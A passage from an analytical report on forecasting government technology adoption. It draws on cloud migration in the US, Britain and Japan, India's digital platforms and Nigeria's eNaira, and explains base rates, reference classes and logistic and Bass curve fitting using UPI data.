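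In June 2026 FedRAMP's online marketplace listed 557 certified services, 37 of them certified under 20x. The programme's director, Pete Waterman, wants thousands within a few years, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services*. These totals count the services agencies may buy. A listed service could have one agency using it or forty, so the total can grow quickly without agencies moving any of their old systems.

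### Britain: most central bodies moved, but old systems remain

Britain made it easier to buy cloud services before it told departments to prefer them. Its G-Cloud framework, which opened in 2012, is a catalogue of suppliers that have already agreed to standard terms, so a public body can choose one without running a full tender. The Cloud First policy followed in 2013.

The best measure of later cloud adoption is a survey covering 120 public organisations in the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025). About 55 per cent of central government organisations, and 46 per cent of all respondents, said that more than 60 per cent of their systems were on the cloud. The Home Office had about 63 per cent of its systems on public cloud, while the NHS in Cambridge still had about 95 per cent on its own premises. Local councils were further behind than central departments, partly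 because they had too few staff to manage a move.

Most of these organisations copied their old systems to the cloud with little re-engineering. Systems moved this way count as adopted, but they may work much as they did before.

The review estimates that legacy systems made up 28 per cent of central government systems in 2024, up from 26 per cent in 2023. It classes a system as legacy if, for example, the supplier no longer supports it or nobody can update it. Elsewhere, the review reports that the number of legacy systems rose *by* 26 per cent, so one of the two passages may be a mistake. The estimates are rough, since about 15 per cent of respondents could not quantify their own legacy systems.

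The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) counted 11 government-wide digital strategies in 25 years, all aimed at dealing with legacy systems. Front-line police were still using a criminal records database dating from 1974. The Home Office began piloting a replacement in September 2025, according to the UK government's *Upgrading outdated legacy systems*. The environment department planned to start moving 19 critical old applications to the cloud in March 2026, 13 years after Cloud First.

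Funding is one reason for the delay. A department can buy its own servers with capital funds, but it pays for cloud services out of its running budget, and many departments told the review that capital was easier to get. Only one in five respondents thought the funding model let them invest in digital services effectively. Half said that money meant for replacing old systems often went elsewhere. The driver licensing agency, for example, had to spend some of its money on new rules for electric vehicles. An agency that buys an AI tool by subscription would have to pay for it from the same running budget.

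### Japan: a legal duty and a fixed date

Japan's 1,788 local authorities ran their own versions of the software for resident registers, taxes, child allowances and similar work. The national government decided to standardise 20 of these tasks, and the main dates are in 総務省's *地方公共団体情報システムの標準化・ガバメントクラウドについて* (2026), a paper by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications:

- December 2020: the cabinet set the 2025 fiscal year, which ended in March 2026, as the target.
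- May 2021: parliament passed a law requiring local authorities to use systems that meet national standards.
- October 2021: the government chose Amazon and Google as the first suppliers of its shared Government Cloud.
- October 2022: the cabinet adopted the detailed policy for the move.

Local authorities must meet the standards, but by law they need only make an effort to use the Government Cloud. The national government pays the full cost of moving and has set aside about 774 billion yen for it.

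Japan's local governments had moved 24,353 of 34,366 systems (70.9 per cent) by the March 2026 deadline, according to 日本時事新聞's *自治体システム、移行後の運用経費は1.8倍 デジタル庁検討会が標準化の検証開始* (2026), a news report on the official review that began in November. According to the same report, 92.8 per cent of the 1,658 authorities in one analysis had put at least some of their main work on the Government Cloud, but 56.8 per cent of all authorities still had at least one late system, so only about 43 per cent had finished. A forecast that Japan's local governments would "move to the cloud by March 2026" could be right or wrong depending on which of these three figures was used to settle it.

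In October 2025, all 20 of the biggest cities with special status expected at least one of their systems to be late, compared with about 30 per cent of towns and villages. Because large cities serve more people, counting all authorities equally makes progress look better than it was for the population as a whole.

Japan also moved its systems very late in the period. About a quarter had moved by the end of December 2025 and 38 per cent by the end of January, and the share passed half in the last two months.

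### How the official estimate of delays grew

The Digital Agency (デジタル庁), which leads the programme, repeatedly estimated how many systems would miss the deadline.

| Estimate as of | Months to deadline | Systems expected to be late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 29 | 702 | 2% |
| January 2025 | 14 | 2,989 | 8.6% |
| July 2025 | 8 | 3,770 | 10.9% |
| October 2025 | 5 | 5,009 | 14.5% |
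| December 2025 | 3 | 8,956 | 25.9% |
| Outcome, March 2026 | 0 | 10,013 | 29.1% |

The first estimate, in デジタル庁's *移行困難システムの把握に関する調査における調査結果の概要（令和5年10月調査時点）* (2024), covered obstacles that an authority could already see in its own systems, such as a mainframe, custom-built software or a vendor that was pulling out. The number of these cases hardly changed afterwards, and the growth came from vendors that did not have enough engineers. デジタル庁's *特定移行支援システムの該当見込み（概要）（令和７年12月末時点）* (2026) attributes 8,539 of the 8,956 expected delays to that cause or similar ones, up from 4,584 two months earlier. The January 2025 figure comes from *自治体情報システムの標準化・ガバメントクラウド移行後の運用経費に係る総合的な対策（案）について* (2025) by 内閣官房 (the Cabinet Secretariat), which also described the work as making steady progress.

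The estimated number of late systems was also closer to a minimum than to a forecast, because authorities reported a system as late only once it clearly could not move in time. Even an authority with a sensible plan could be late, because its plan did not allow for more than a thousand others needing the same engineers in the same months. A single national deadline for AI could cause a similar shortage.

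### From approval to full operation

Two local authorities, Itabashi ward in Tokyo and the city of Izumo in western Japan, have published enough to show where the time goes.

1. Choosing suppliers. Japan chose its first cloud suppliers five months after the law passed. In the United States, the final security review now takes a month or less, though vendors need time to prepare for it.
2. Writing the specification. Japan's detailed policy came a year after the first suppliers. The ministries have since revised the standards 115 times, and each revision can mean more work for vendors.
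3. Planning and buying. Itabashi settled its approach to procurement in November 2022 and its plan in March 2023, with a launch date of January 2026. These dates are in 板橋区's *自治体情報システムの標準化移行延伸について* (2025).
4. Building the software. Izumo planned to launch all 20 services on 5 January 2026, but the developer delivered its software late, which delayed testing. The city explains this in 出雲市's *住民情報系システム標準化対応について*.
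5. Moving data and testing. Izumo's tests showed that some tax records would not transfer to the new system and that the change would affect the certificates residents print at convenience stores. It postponed ten services by a year, to January 2027. Itabashi also postponed its move after a vendor's staff shortage delayed tests due in July 2025.
6. Deciding to go live. In December 2025 the Digital Agency reminded authorities to check their test results and make sure each department could keep working. デジタル庁's *標準準拠システムへの円滑かつ安全な移行に係る留意事項について* (2025) leaves the final decision, and the responsibility for it, with each authority. An official who would take the blame for a failed launch has good reason to wait.
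7. Running it well. The government wanted running costs to fall by at least 30 per cent from their 2018 level. Instead, it estimates that they will rise from about 140 billion yen a year before the move to 250 billion in the 2026 fiscal year. Rising wages and prices explain part of the increase. The Digital Agency also says that meeting the deadline took priority over adapting systems to the cloud.

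In a survey of 62 Tokyo municipalities reported by 日本時事新聞, 69.4 per cent said the new systems had increased their workload, and 1.6 per cent said services to residents had improved. Some of the extra work may disappear as staff get used to the systems.

Moving some systems late also creates work on the systems that moved on time. If a city's resident register has moved but its tax system has not, the city needs extra software to convert data between them. An agency that adds AI to one step of its casework may need similar software if the next step still runs on an old system.

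### Years to half of systems, and slippage

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy date | February 2011 | 2013 | December 2020 (target); May 2021 (law) |
| First contracts | Gap | 2012 (G-Cloud) | October 2021 |
| Share of systems moved | Gap | More than 60% of systems in about 55% of central organisations (2025 review) | 70.9% by March 2026 |
| Cloud share of IT spending | About 3% (2016, projected) | Gap | Gap |
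| Years from policy to half of systems | Gap | About 11 at most, central government only | About 5 |

Japan's five years is probably near the fast end for a whole tier of government, because local authorities there had a legal duty to move, a deadline and full funding. The British figure is an upper limit because central government may have passed the halfway point years before the survey. It also counts organisations rather than systems.

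Only Japan's record gives a usable estimate of delays. About 30 per cent of systems missed the deadline, and the Digital Agency expects about 10 per cent to be more than a year late. It aims to move the rest within roughly five years. *マイナンバー行政の全体像 カード保有84.5％、自治体システムの3割は移行遅れ* (春夏冬, 2026) attributes 9,590 of the 10,013 late systems to vendors' staff shortages. The expected finish dates may slip again because they depend on the same vendors.

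One country is weak evidence for a base rate, and neither the American nor the British policy set a comparable deadline for moving most systems. Until other countries publish similar counts, forecasters can start from Japan's figures and keep a wide range around them. They should also treat an official count of expected delays as a minimum. In October 2025, five months before the deadline, that count implied that about 85 per cent of Japan's systems would move on time. A forecast based on it that at least 80 per cent would make the deadline would have been nine percentage points too high.

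## Choosing comparison cases without leaving out the failures

Japan's move to shared cloud systems is a single case, and a base rate needs many. The cases that come to mind first, such as Aadhaar and UPI, are famous because they grew. Because of survivorship bias, a forecaster who looks only at successful systems will overestimate how often similar systems succeed, and probably how fast.

### A procedure for building the class

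1. List every launched system of one type, for example every national digital identity since 2000. Search laws, budgets, tenders and launch announcements, because governments publish those whether or not the system later succeeds. Surveys of working systems, such as Fetter and colleagues' search of 210 countries, are a good start, but they miss systems that closed earlier, such as GOV.UK Verify.
2. Record what happened to each one. Set the threshold for success before looking at the results. Mark a system as undecided if it is too young to judge, and note its age. Count a relaunch as a new case, so that it does not erase the earlier failure.
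3. Score each system on the traits that matter for AI in state services.
4. Give more weight to the systems that resemble the AI tool in question.
5. Report the answer under several reasonable choices of class and weights.

Five traits seem to matter most for the third step:

- Who adopts. Agencies need a budget, a contract and security approval, while people mostly need a reason and a phone.
- Network effects. A payment system gains value as others join, and many AI tools for officials do not.
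- Compulsion. A legal duty or a cut-off date can bring in adopters who see no benefit.
- Cost of error. A customer can repeat a failed payment, but a wrong decision on a benefit can leave someone without income.
- Dependence on old systems. A tool that has to read a 30-year-old database will arrive later than one that stands alone.

### India's less famous platforms

India shows how much the choice of cases matters, because it launched both the famous systems and several that spread less well. DigiLocker stores official documents online. DIKSHA offers school lessons and teacher training. Account Aggregator lets customers authorise one financial institution to fetch their records from another. The Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC) lets a buyer using one app order from a seller on another.

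The table's newer figures for Aadhaar, UPI and DIKSHA, and the number of ONDC sellers, come from the Press Information Bureau's *Empowering Governance through Digital Infrastructure* (2026), an Indian government summary. IANS (2026) reports the DigiLocker figures that a minister gave parliament. The rest come from Sahamati's *Account Aggregator Crosses 500 Million Consents* (2026) and ONDC's *Building Bharat's Digital Commerce Infrastructure*, both published by the bodies that run the networks.

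| Platform | Started | Reach | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar | 2010 | Over 1.45 billion numbers issued | About 74 million checks a day (2024–25) |
| DigiLocker | 2015 | 724 million registered users | 729 million document accesses in three years |
| UPI | 2016 | 555 million people | 24.7 billion payments in November 2026 |
| DIKSHA | 2017 | 23.5 million registered users | 358,000 users a day |
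| Account Aggregator | 2021 | Over 310 million linked accounts | 11.8% of retail and small-business loans (2025–26) |
| ONDC | 2022 | 500,000 sellers | 218 million transactions (2025–26) |

DigiLocker has more registered users than UPI, but DigiLocker's users opened only about one document each in three years. The three-year period may be a mistake, because IANS also applies it to another platform's total, which the Press Information Bureau seems to count from that platform's launch. If the DigiLocker figure also dates from launch, its users opened documents even less often. Outlook Business' *Why India's Digital Infrastructure Struggles Beyond UPI and Aadhaar* gives 545 million registered users for July 2025, and the number grew by a third in the next 13 months. The article also describes a woman in Varanasi who missed a university deadline because DigiLocker could not find her school certificates.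 Many universities still ask for paper copies.

DIKSHA could count as a success or a failure. *From UPI to ONDC* (Balakrishnan and Srinivasan, 2025) calls it a standout and credits it with more than 5.8 billion learning sessions, but only 1.5 per cent of its registered users open it on a given day. The session count is also doubtful, because a running total cannot fall, yet a year later the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) gave a total of 5.66 billion.

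ONDC is harder still to classify. Its transactions keep growing. ONDC's *Our journey* dates the 250 millionth to June 2025 and the 500 millionth to July 2026, which is about 19 million a month, twice the 9 million that the Press Information Bureau reports. But the government had promoted ONDC mainly as an alternative to the big shopping and food delivery apps, and ThePrint's *Three yrs since launch, govt-backed e-commerce network ONDC is a tortoise* (2025) found that retail orders fell from 6.5 million in October 2024 to 4.3 million in April 2025. Over the year to April 2025, taxi, metro and other travel bookings rose from 3.6 million a month to 9.4 million. A forecaster would therefore record a setback if the threshold had been set in retail orders, but steady growth if it had been set in total transactions.

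Subsidies probably explain part of ONDC's early retail growth. LocalCircles links the fall to a cut in the monthly cap on incentives for participating firms, from 30 million rupees to about 3 million. A former ONDC executive disputed this, telling ThePrint that the incentives were always meant to shrink. Free trials could inflate early use of AI tools in the same way, so a forecaster should measure adoption after any discount ends.

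Account Aggregator shows why undecided cases need their own category. In June 2025 Balakrishnan and Srinivasan described its adoption as low. Fifteen months later it was involved in more than a tenth of retail and small-business loans by number. They had said growth would depend on building it into visible uses such as loan eligibility, and lending is now its largest use. Linked accounts rose from 284.6 million in March 2026, according to the Department of Financial Services, to more than 310 million by September. A forecaster who recorded it as a failure in 2025 would now have to correct the base rate.

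Someone who looks only at Aadhaar and UPI finds two successes out of two. Judged by use, the six platforms include two clear successes, one likely success, one mixed case and two with little sign of regular use by most of the people they were built for. The six also leave out some platforms, such as India's national health data system, which is still at an early stage.

### The explanation from IIM Bangalore

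Balakrishnan and Srinivasan, of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, argue that a system spreads when a central body coordinates it and people have a compelling reason to use it. The reason was welfare payments for Aadhaar and everyday purchases for UPI. Platforms that rely on banks, shops or states to organise themselves take longer to spread.

In the Indian cases, adoption seems to depend more on a compelling use than on central coordination. The central government runs DigiLocker, but its use is modest. Charru Malhotra, a professor of e-governance quoted in Outlook Business, points to how often people need each service. People pay for things every day but retrieve a school certificate only a few times in their lives.

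But it is easy to call a use compelling once people have taken it up. The score helps with forecasting only if someone assigns it before the result is known, ideally by asking how often a typical user will need the system and what they do now instead. A follow-up article, *Transforming India's DPI* (Prabhu and Srinivasan, 2026), sorts systems into three stages: implementation, adoption and "leverage", when other services build on the system. It places Account Aggregator in the adoption stage but, a few paragraphs later, lists it among the systems with leveraged ecosystems. Two people scoring separately and then comparing their scores would catch slips like this.

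DIGIT, the Indian system most similar to government AI, gets the least attention. It is software for municipal work such as property tax, building permits and complaints. By 2024 it had reached more than 3,500 local bodies in at least 16 states. Use varied widely, and Balakrishnan and Srinivasan attribute the differences to staff training and incentives rather than the technology. DIGIT deserves more weight than UPI in a forecast of AI adoption because agencies adopt it and officials use it, as with most AI tools in government.

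### A central bank currency that few people used

A central bank digital currency is electronic money that a central bank issues to the public, as it does banknotes. Nigeria launched the eNaira, the first such currency in Africa for everyday use, in October 2021. By June 2026 it had "millions of wallets" but had processed about 22 billion naira, according to WeeTracker's *Nigeria Plans Salvage Job For Its eNaira Digital Currency Flop* (2026). That is less than 100 naira per Nigerian in nearly five years.

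Other measures also show low adoption of the eNaira. *A Cross-Country Evaluation of Sentiment Toward Digital Payment Systems in Africa* (Agadagba, Kilasara and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it had reached 0.8 per cent of bank accounts by mid-2023. *Engineer Says Empty eNaira Float Caused FCMB Web Retest to Fail* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an International Monetary Fund review which found that 98.5 per cent of wallets were unused in any given week of the first year.

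Nigeria's central bank blames the eNaira's struggles on weak engagement with banks and other partners, poor integration, limited resources and too little publicity, according to Legit.ng's *CBN Announces New Plan for eNaira in Bold 2028 Vision Document*. All of these imply that more effort would have helped. TechCabal's *The eNaira struggled as a wallet* (2026) gives a simpler reason, that the eNaira offered little that existing apps did not. TechCabal's explanation seems stronger, because Nigerians were taking up mobile money in the same years. The case also counts against the idea that central coordination is enough, since the central bank itself issued the eNaira.

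The central bank now wants to use the eNaira behind the scenes, for government payments and cross-border transfers. A forecaster should keep the public wallet on the list as a failure and add the new role as an undecided case. Zimbabwe's digital currency has spread further, though much of the economy still avoids it. Agadagba and colleagues think it probably spread further because the government made it the official currency in 2024.

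### Why 8 in 22 is not a base rate

Evans and Pirchio's study of mobile money includes failures, but they deliberately balanced the sample, so its 8 strong successes in 22 countries reflect how they chose the countries.

Suppose 48 countries had launched mobile money and it had taken off in 8 of them. The true success rate would be 17 per cent. A researcher who studied all 8 successes and 8 of the 40 failures would find a rate of 50 per cent.

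The timings are still useful because choosing cases by outcome does not change how long the successes took, unless the researchers preferred fast ones. But the median of 17 months to strong take-off is probably a little short, because the data ended before some slower countries took off.

A balanced sample can also show how much a trait should change a forecast. Light regulation was present in 7 of the 8 strong successes and 1 of the 8 failures, so it was seven times as common among successes. If another source put the base rate of success at 20 per cent, the odds would be 1 to 4. Light regulation would multiply those odds by seven, to 7 to 4, which is a probability of about 64 per cent. But with one fewer lightly regulated success and one more lightly regulated failure, the multiplier would be three and the forecast 43 per cent. The calculation also treats regulation as separate from poverty,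 but Evans and Pirchio could not separate the two.

### Chance of take-off and time to scale

"How long do such systems take?" combines two quantities that need separate estimates. One is the chance that a launched system ever takes off. The other is the time that successful systems take to reach a given scale. For a system that has just launched:

chance of reaching scale by year t = p × F(t)

Here p is the chance that a system ever reaches scale, and F(t) is the share of eventual successes that have reached it by year t. If 40 per cent of systems eventually succeed, and half of those take five years or less, a new system has a 20 per cent chance of reaching scale within five years. A forecaster who studied only the successes would estimate the chance at 50 per cent.

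An average of adoption times leaves out systems that never reached the threshold. Five identity systems have an estimated date for reaching half the population, half of adults or half of cardholders, and their median time is 5.5 years. GOV.UK Verify never reached half, so the median excludes it.

The same two numbers show how to treat a system that has been running for some years without taking off. Its remaining chance of success is:

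p × (1 − F(t)) ÷ (1 − p × F(t))

With the figures above, a system that has not taken off after five years still has a 25 per cent chance of doing so, down from 40 per cent at launch. Lowering the estimate gradually as a system ages is better than assuming it will take off "quickly or not at all".

Evidence about how fast systems are adopted is often little help in estimating how likely they are to fail, and vice versa. For example, the BIS regression on instant payments covers speed, so it cannot show how many such systems fail. For AI in government, the chance of failure is harder to estimate than the speed of adoption, because the US inventory does not reliably track a pilot from one year to the next.

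### Weighting cases by similarity

Suppose the question is whether half of the eligible offices will be using an AI tool for assessing benefit claims within five years of its launch, and offices are free to refuse it. Each mark in the table is a trait that a past system shares with this tool, and a system's weight is its number of marks.

| System | Agencies adopt | Weak network effects | No compulsion | Costly errors | Old government systems | Weight | Half using it within five years? |
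|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local government cloud, Japan | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | 4 | Yes, from the 2021 law |
| GOV.UK Verify | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 | No |
| Online ID card, Germany | | | ✓ | | ✓ | 2 | No |
| Aadhaar fingerprint checks | | | | ✓ | ✓ | 2 | No |
| M-Pesa, Kenya | | | ✓ | | | 1 | Yes (households) |
| eNaira, Nigeria | | | ✓ | | | 1 | No |
| Pix, Brazil | | | | | | 0 | Yes |
| CoDi, Mexico | | | | | | 0 | No |

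Several of the marks are debatable, and the answer depends heavily on choices like these:

| Choice | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All eight, equally weighted | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Weighted by similarity | 5 of 13 points (38%) |
| Weighted, with Japan counted from the cabinet's target of December 2020 | 1 of 13 points (8%) |
| Payment systems only | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Identity systems only | 0 of 3 |

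The first two rows agree by coincidence. In the weighted version, four of the five successful points come from Japan, and Japan counts as a success only if the period starts with the law of May 2021. Five years after the cabinet set its target, only about a quarter of systems had moved.

Weighting also leaves less evidence than the number of rows suggests. A common measure of effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 169 ÷ 35, or about 4.8, so the eight systems provide about as much information as five equally weighted ones.

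None of these percentages is a base rate for AI. Choosing the eight systems for their clear verdicts repeats the problem with the 8-in-22 figure. Estimating a base rate would need the full list from the first step of the procedure.

### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many classes, and those classes can have very different records. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. A minister who wants to promise fast adoption can compare AI with Pix, an opponent can compare it with GOV.UK Verify, and both can say they are taking the outside view.

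Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this criticism in a 2010 essay, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He accepts that the outside view works well if the new case is much like the old ones, as when students predict when they will finish an essay. He objects to using it for a new kind of thing, where each side can pick a reference class that suits its position and treat the argument as over. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people used the phrase for too many things. These included reference class forecasting, which has some evidence behind it, but also extending trends, deferring to experts and dismissing ideas that sound strange. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method instead.

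Both criticisms are fair, and the procedure above partly answers them. A forecaster who lists every system, fixes the threshold and writes down the weights before working out the result has much less room to choose a convenient class. If the forecaster also publishes the result for several classes, the minister and the opponent would have to say which trait makes Pix or Verify the better comparison, and other people could check whether they are right.

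Reasoning only from the details of the case does not avoid the problem either, because an estimate based on a good pilot still depends on a belief about how often good pilots lead to wide use. That belief is also a base rate, and usually nobody has counted the cases behind it.

Part of Yudkowsky's objection remains. If AI tools differ from every earlier system in a way that affects adoption, no weighting of old cases will correct for it. His own test suggests that the old cases should work best for steps that are much the same for an AI tool as for earlier software, such as winning a contract, passing a security review and connecting to an old database. We can learn much less from them about how quickly officials will trust an AI tool's judgment or how fast the tools will improve, so a forecast should allow a wider range for both.

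## Fitting adoption curves and reading their uncertainty

A comparison class shows how often similar systems succeeded and how long the successes took. To estimate adoption in a given year, a forecaster also needs a curve. A curve is easy to fit to past figures and often matches them closely, but it can still forecast very poorly, mainly because early figures contain little information about where adoption will level off.

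### The logistic curve

The logistic curve is the standard S-shaped curve:

y(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − t0)))

Here y(t) is the level of adoption at time t, K is the ceiling on adoption, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The midpoint, t0, is when adoption reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest. The growth rate, r, sets how steep the curve is.

The curve follows from a simple rule about growth:

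growth per year = r × y × (1 − y ÷ K)

While y is small, the part in brackets is close to 1, and adoption grows by nearly the same percentage each year. As y approaches K, the part in brackets falls towards zero and growth stops.

A useful summary of the curve is the time it takes to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling:

1. At 10 per cent of the ceiling, the bottom of the fraction equals 10, so the exponential term is 9. That gives t = t0 − ln(9) ÷ r.
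2. At 90 per cent, the exponential term is 1/9, which gives t = t0 + ln(9) ÷ r.
3. The difference is 2 × ln(9) ÷ r, or ln(81) ÷ r, which is about 4.39 ÷ r.

The rise takes almost nine years at a growth rate of 0.5 a year and less than four and a half at a rate of 1. The formula does not include the ceiling, K, so a system that stops at a fifth of the population can rise towards its ceiling as quickly as one that reaches everybody.

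The formula can also be rearranged:

ln(y ÷ (K − y)) = r × (t − t0)

The left-hand side rises in a straight line over time, so if the forecaster knows the ceiling, two observations are enough to find r. The forecaster calculates the left-hand side for each observation, subtracts the earlier value from the later one, and divides by the number of years between them.

### The Bass model

The logistic curve does not explain why anyone adopts first. Frank Bass proposed a model in 1969 that does, and Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many versions that followed. It starts with the people or agencies that have not yet adopted:

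rate of adoption among those who have not yet adopted = p + q × F(t)

F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted. The coefficient of innovation, p, measures the pull towards adopting that does not depend on what others have done. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the influence of those who have adopted. (This p is different from the chance of success in the previous section.)

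Suppose p is 0.02 and q is 0.4 a year. At launch, the remaining agencies adopt at a rate of 2 per cent a year. Once half have adopted, the rate among the rest is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 22 per cent a year.

Solving the equation gives the share of eventual adopters at any time:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p + q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q ÷ p) × e^(−(p + q)t))

Multiplying F(t) by m, the number of eventual adopters, gives the total number of adopters by time t. New adoptions peak ln(q ÷ p) ÷ (p + q) years after launch, which is about seven years in this example. If p is at least as large as q, new adoptions are highest at launch and the curve has no S shape. If p is zero, the model becomes a logistic curve with r equal to q, and adoption never starts unless somebody has already adopted.

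Langrené and colleagues conclude that an innovation can fail because it has too few early adopters, too few imitators or both. They also describe a version of the model that subtracts users who give up. In the example above, if a tenth of users stopped each year, adoption would level off at about 77 per cent of m. Agencies also retire AI tools, so a forecaster who counts only new adoptions may set the ceiling too high.

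### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem using the growth rule above. When adoption is far below the ceiling, K, y ÷ K is close to zero whatever K is, so early data give a good estimate of r and almost none of K. After the midpoint, new data improve the estimate of K but add little to the estimate of r.

Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves that grow at a constant percentage rate until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the one with the lowest ceiling starts to slow, so before then a forecaster could not tell them apart even with unlimited perfect observations.

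Real adopters can produce the same effect if the first ones differ from the rest. The first agencies to use an AI tool may be those with spare money and skilled staff. Their record would then contain no information about whether or when the other agencies will follow.

The same paper tests how far outside knowledge helps. In 500 simulated trials, the researchers drew five slightly noisy observations from the first half of a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. Knowing the growth rate did not bring the individual estimates closer together. The test was fairly easy because the researchers assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

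Forecasters outside the laboratory do worse. A paper published in July 2020 used a logistic model to predict a worldwide total of about 14 million Covid-19 infections, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. Sandberg and colleagues find that such forecasts tend to place the curve's midpoint close to the present and its ceiling near twice the current level.

### How biased the estimates are

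The choice of curve is uncertain as well. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological forecasting*, identified 29 models that researchers had recommended for such forecasts and sorted them by when growth starts to slow. They simulated data from known processes and found that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance" for picking the right model. The curve that best fits past adoption may therefore not forecast best.

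In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997), Van Den Bulte and Lilien fitted the Bass model to 12 innovations and tracked how its estimates changed as they added later observations. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5 per cent, q fell by 10 per cent and p rose by 15 per cent. Each estimate drifted in a consistent direction, so the errors were systematic rather than random.

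They also simulated data from a true Bass process, to rule out a wrong model as the cause, and found drift of about the same size. In conditions typical of marketing, the fit could underestimate m and p by 20 per cent and overestimate q by 30 per cent. The bias was worse when the data were noisy, observations were few, or adoption was still far from its ceiling. All three conditions apply to AI in government. Adding parameters to make the model more flexible increased the drift in six innovations.

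*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, also warns that logistic curves tend to flatten "as early and as low" as the fitting procedure allows. It recommends trying several fits, usually with more weight on recent data, and favouring the one with the highest ceiling.

A curve that fits the data well can also leave a wide range of possible ceilings. Kapur, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Studying BHIM App Adoption using Bass Model*, fitted the Bass model to the first two years of BHIM, the Indian government's own UPI app. The fit explained 92.5 per cent of the variation, but the interval around the estimated ceiling of 45.4 million ran from 23.6 to 67.1 million. The interval for q, the imitation coefficient, included zero, so the data could not establish that imitation played any part. The results therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that personal recommendations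 mattered more than publicity.

An estimated ceiling on the number of adopters does not limit how much they use a system, either. Free Press Journal's *India's Digital Payments Boom* (2026) reports that monthly payments through BHIM rose from 39 million to 165 million during 2025, eight years after the researchers' starting period.

### A test on UPI's early years

UPI's first years allow a fair test because we can now compare a forecast made in 2019 with what happened. The table shows UPI payments in billions for years running from April to March. Growth is the average yearly rate since the row above.

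| Year | Payments (billions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 0.018 | |
| 2017–18 | 0.915 | 51-fold |
| 2018–19 | 5.35 | 485% |
| 2021–22 | 46.0 | 105% |
| 2023–24 | 131.2 | 69% |
| 2024–25 | 185.9 | 42% |
| 2025–26 | 241.6 | 30% |

The totals originate with NPCI, which runs UPI, and the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank. The first total and the last, for 2024–25, are finance ministry figures reported in Free Press Journal's *UPI Transactions Grew 114% in 8 Fiscals, Digital Payments Up 41%* (2025). EximGuru gives the second and third, from the central bank's annual report. The 2021–22 total is from *Predicting Adoption of Next Generation Digital Technology Utilizing the Adoption-Diffusion Model Fit* (Singh, Singh and Singh, 2023), and the 2023–24 total is from India's Department of Financial Services.

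Calculating growth from the totals is safer than copying a percentage. EximGuru gives the 2018–19 rise as 83 per cent, but its own totals show a nearly sixfold increase, which NDTV reports correctly.

A forecaster working in April 2019 would have had the first three rows. Exactly one logistic curve passes through three equally spaced points, and here its ceiling is 5.8 billion payments a year. On that curve, UPI had already reached 92 per cent of its ceiling and would hardly grow further. In October 2019, UPI passed one billion payments in a single month (Dazeinfo, *Number of UPI Transactions in India by Month*, 2019), a rate of 12 billion a year and about double the fitted ceiling. By 2025–26, UPI was handling 41 times that ceiling.

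The first row is part of the problem, because 2016–17 contains only about seven months of real activity. The finance ministry dates UPI's launch to 25 August 2016, after a small trial that began in April, and Dazeinfo gives just 93,000 payments for that August. A more careful forecaster could have dropped that year and used the October 2019 rate as the third point. The ceiling would then have been 14.3 billion, still only a seventeenth of the 2025–26 total. One later observation more than doubled the estimate, which is the drift that Van Den Bulte and Lilien describe, on a much larger scale.

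With only two full years of data, 2017–18 and 2018–19, the ceiling could be anything above 5.35 billion. Every curve in the next table fits both years exactly.

| Assumed ceiling (billions a year) | Growth rate r | Forecast for 2021–22 | Forecast for 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.44 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 1.86 | 48 | 50 |
| 100 | 1.81 | 93 | 100 |
| 250 | 1.78 | 206 | 250 |
| 500 | 1.78 | 345 | 500 |
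| *What happened* | | *46* | *242* |

The growth rates are almost the same for any ceiling of 50 billion or more, but the forecasts for 2025–26 differ tenfold. None of the curves is accurate for both 2021–22 and 2025–26. The curve with a ceiling of 50 billion is close for 2021–22 but then stops growing, while the one with a ceiling of 250 billion is close for 2025–26 but more than four times too high for 2021–22.

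UPI's growth slowed over many years, much more gradually than any logistic curve fitted to its early figures would predict. Payment counts measure use, and existing users went on to pay more often, so the curve's ceiling was probably rising.

### Later forecasts of UPI

More data helps, but the ceiling is still uncertain. The logistic curve through the totals for 2021–22, 2023–24 and 2025–26 has a ceiling of 334 billion payments a year and a growth rate of 0.70. It gives 189 billion for 2024–25, a year left out of the fit, which is close to the true total of 186 billion. It gives 281 billion for 2026–27. Dataful's monthly counts for April to September 2026 add up to 140.5 billion, so the forecast will be right only if the second half of the year is no busier than the first. Payments in November were higher than in any of those six months, so the ceiling is probably too low.

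Singh and colleagues fitted three kinds of S-curve to UPI's record. The best fit, the Harvey model, gave a forecast of 644 billion payments in 2030–31, while the logistic curve above gives 330 billion. To reach 644 billion, UPI would have to grow by about 22 per cent a year from its 2025–26 level, roughly its pace in November 2026. Growth has slowed in every period since launch, so 644 billion looks too high, though 330 billion is probably too low.

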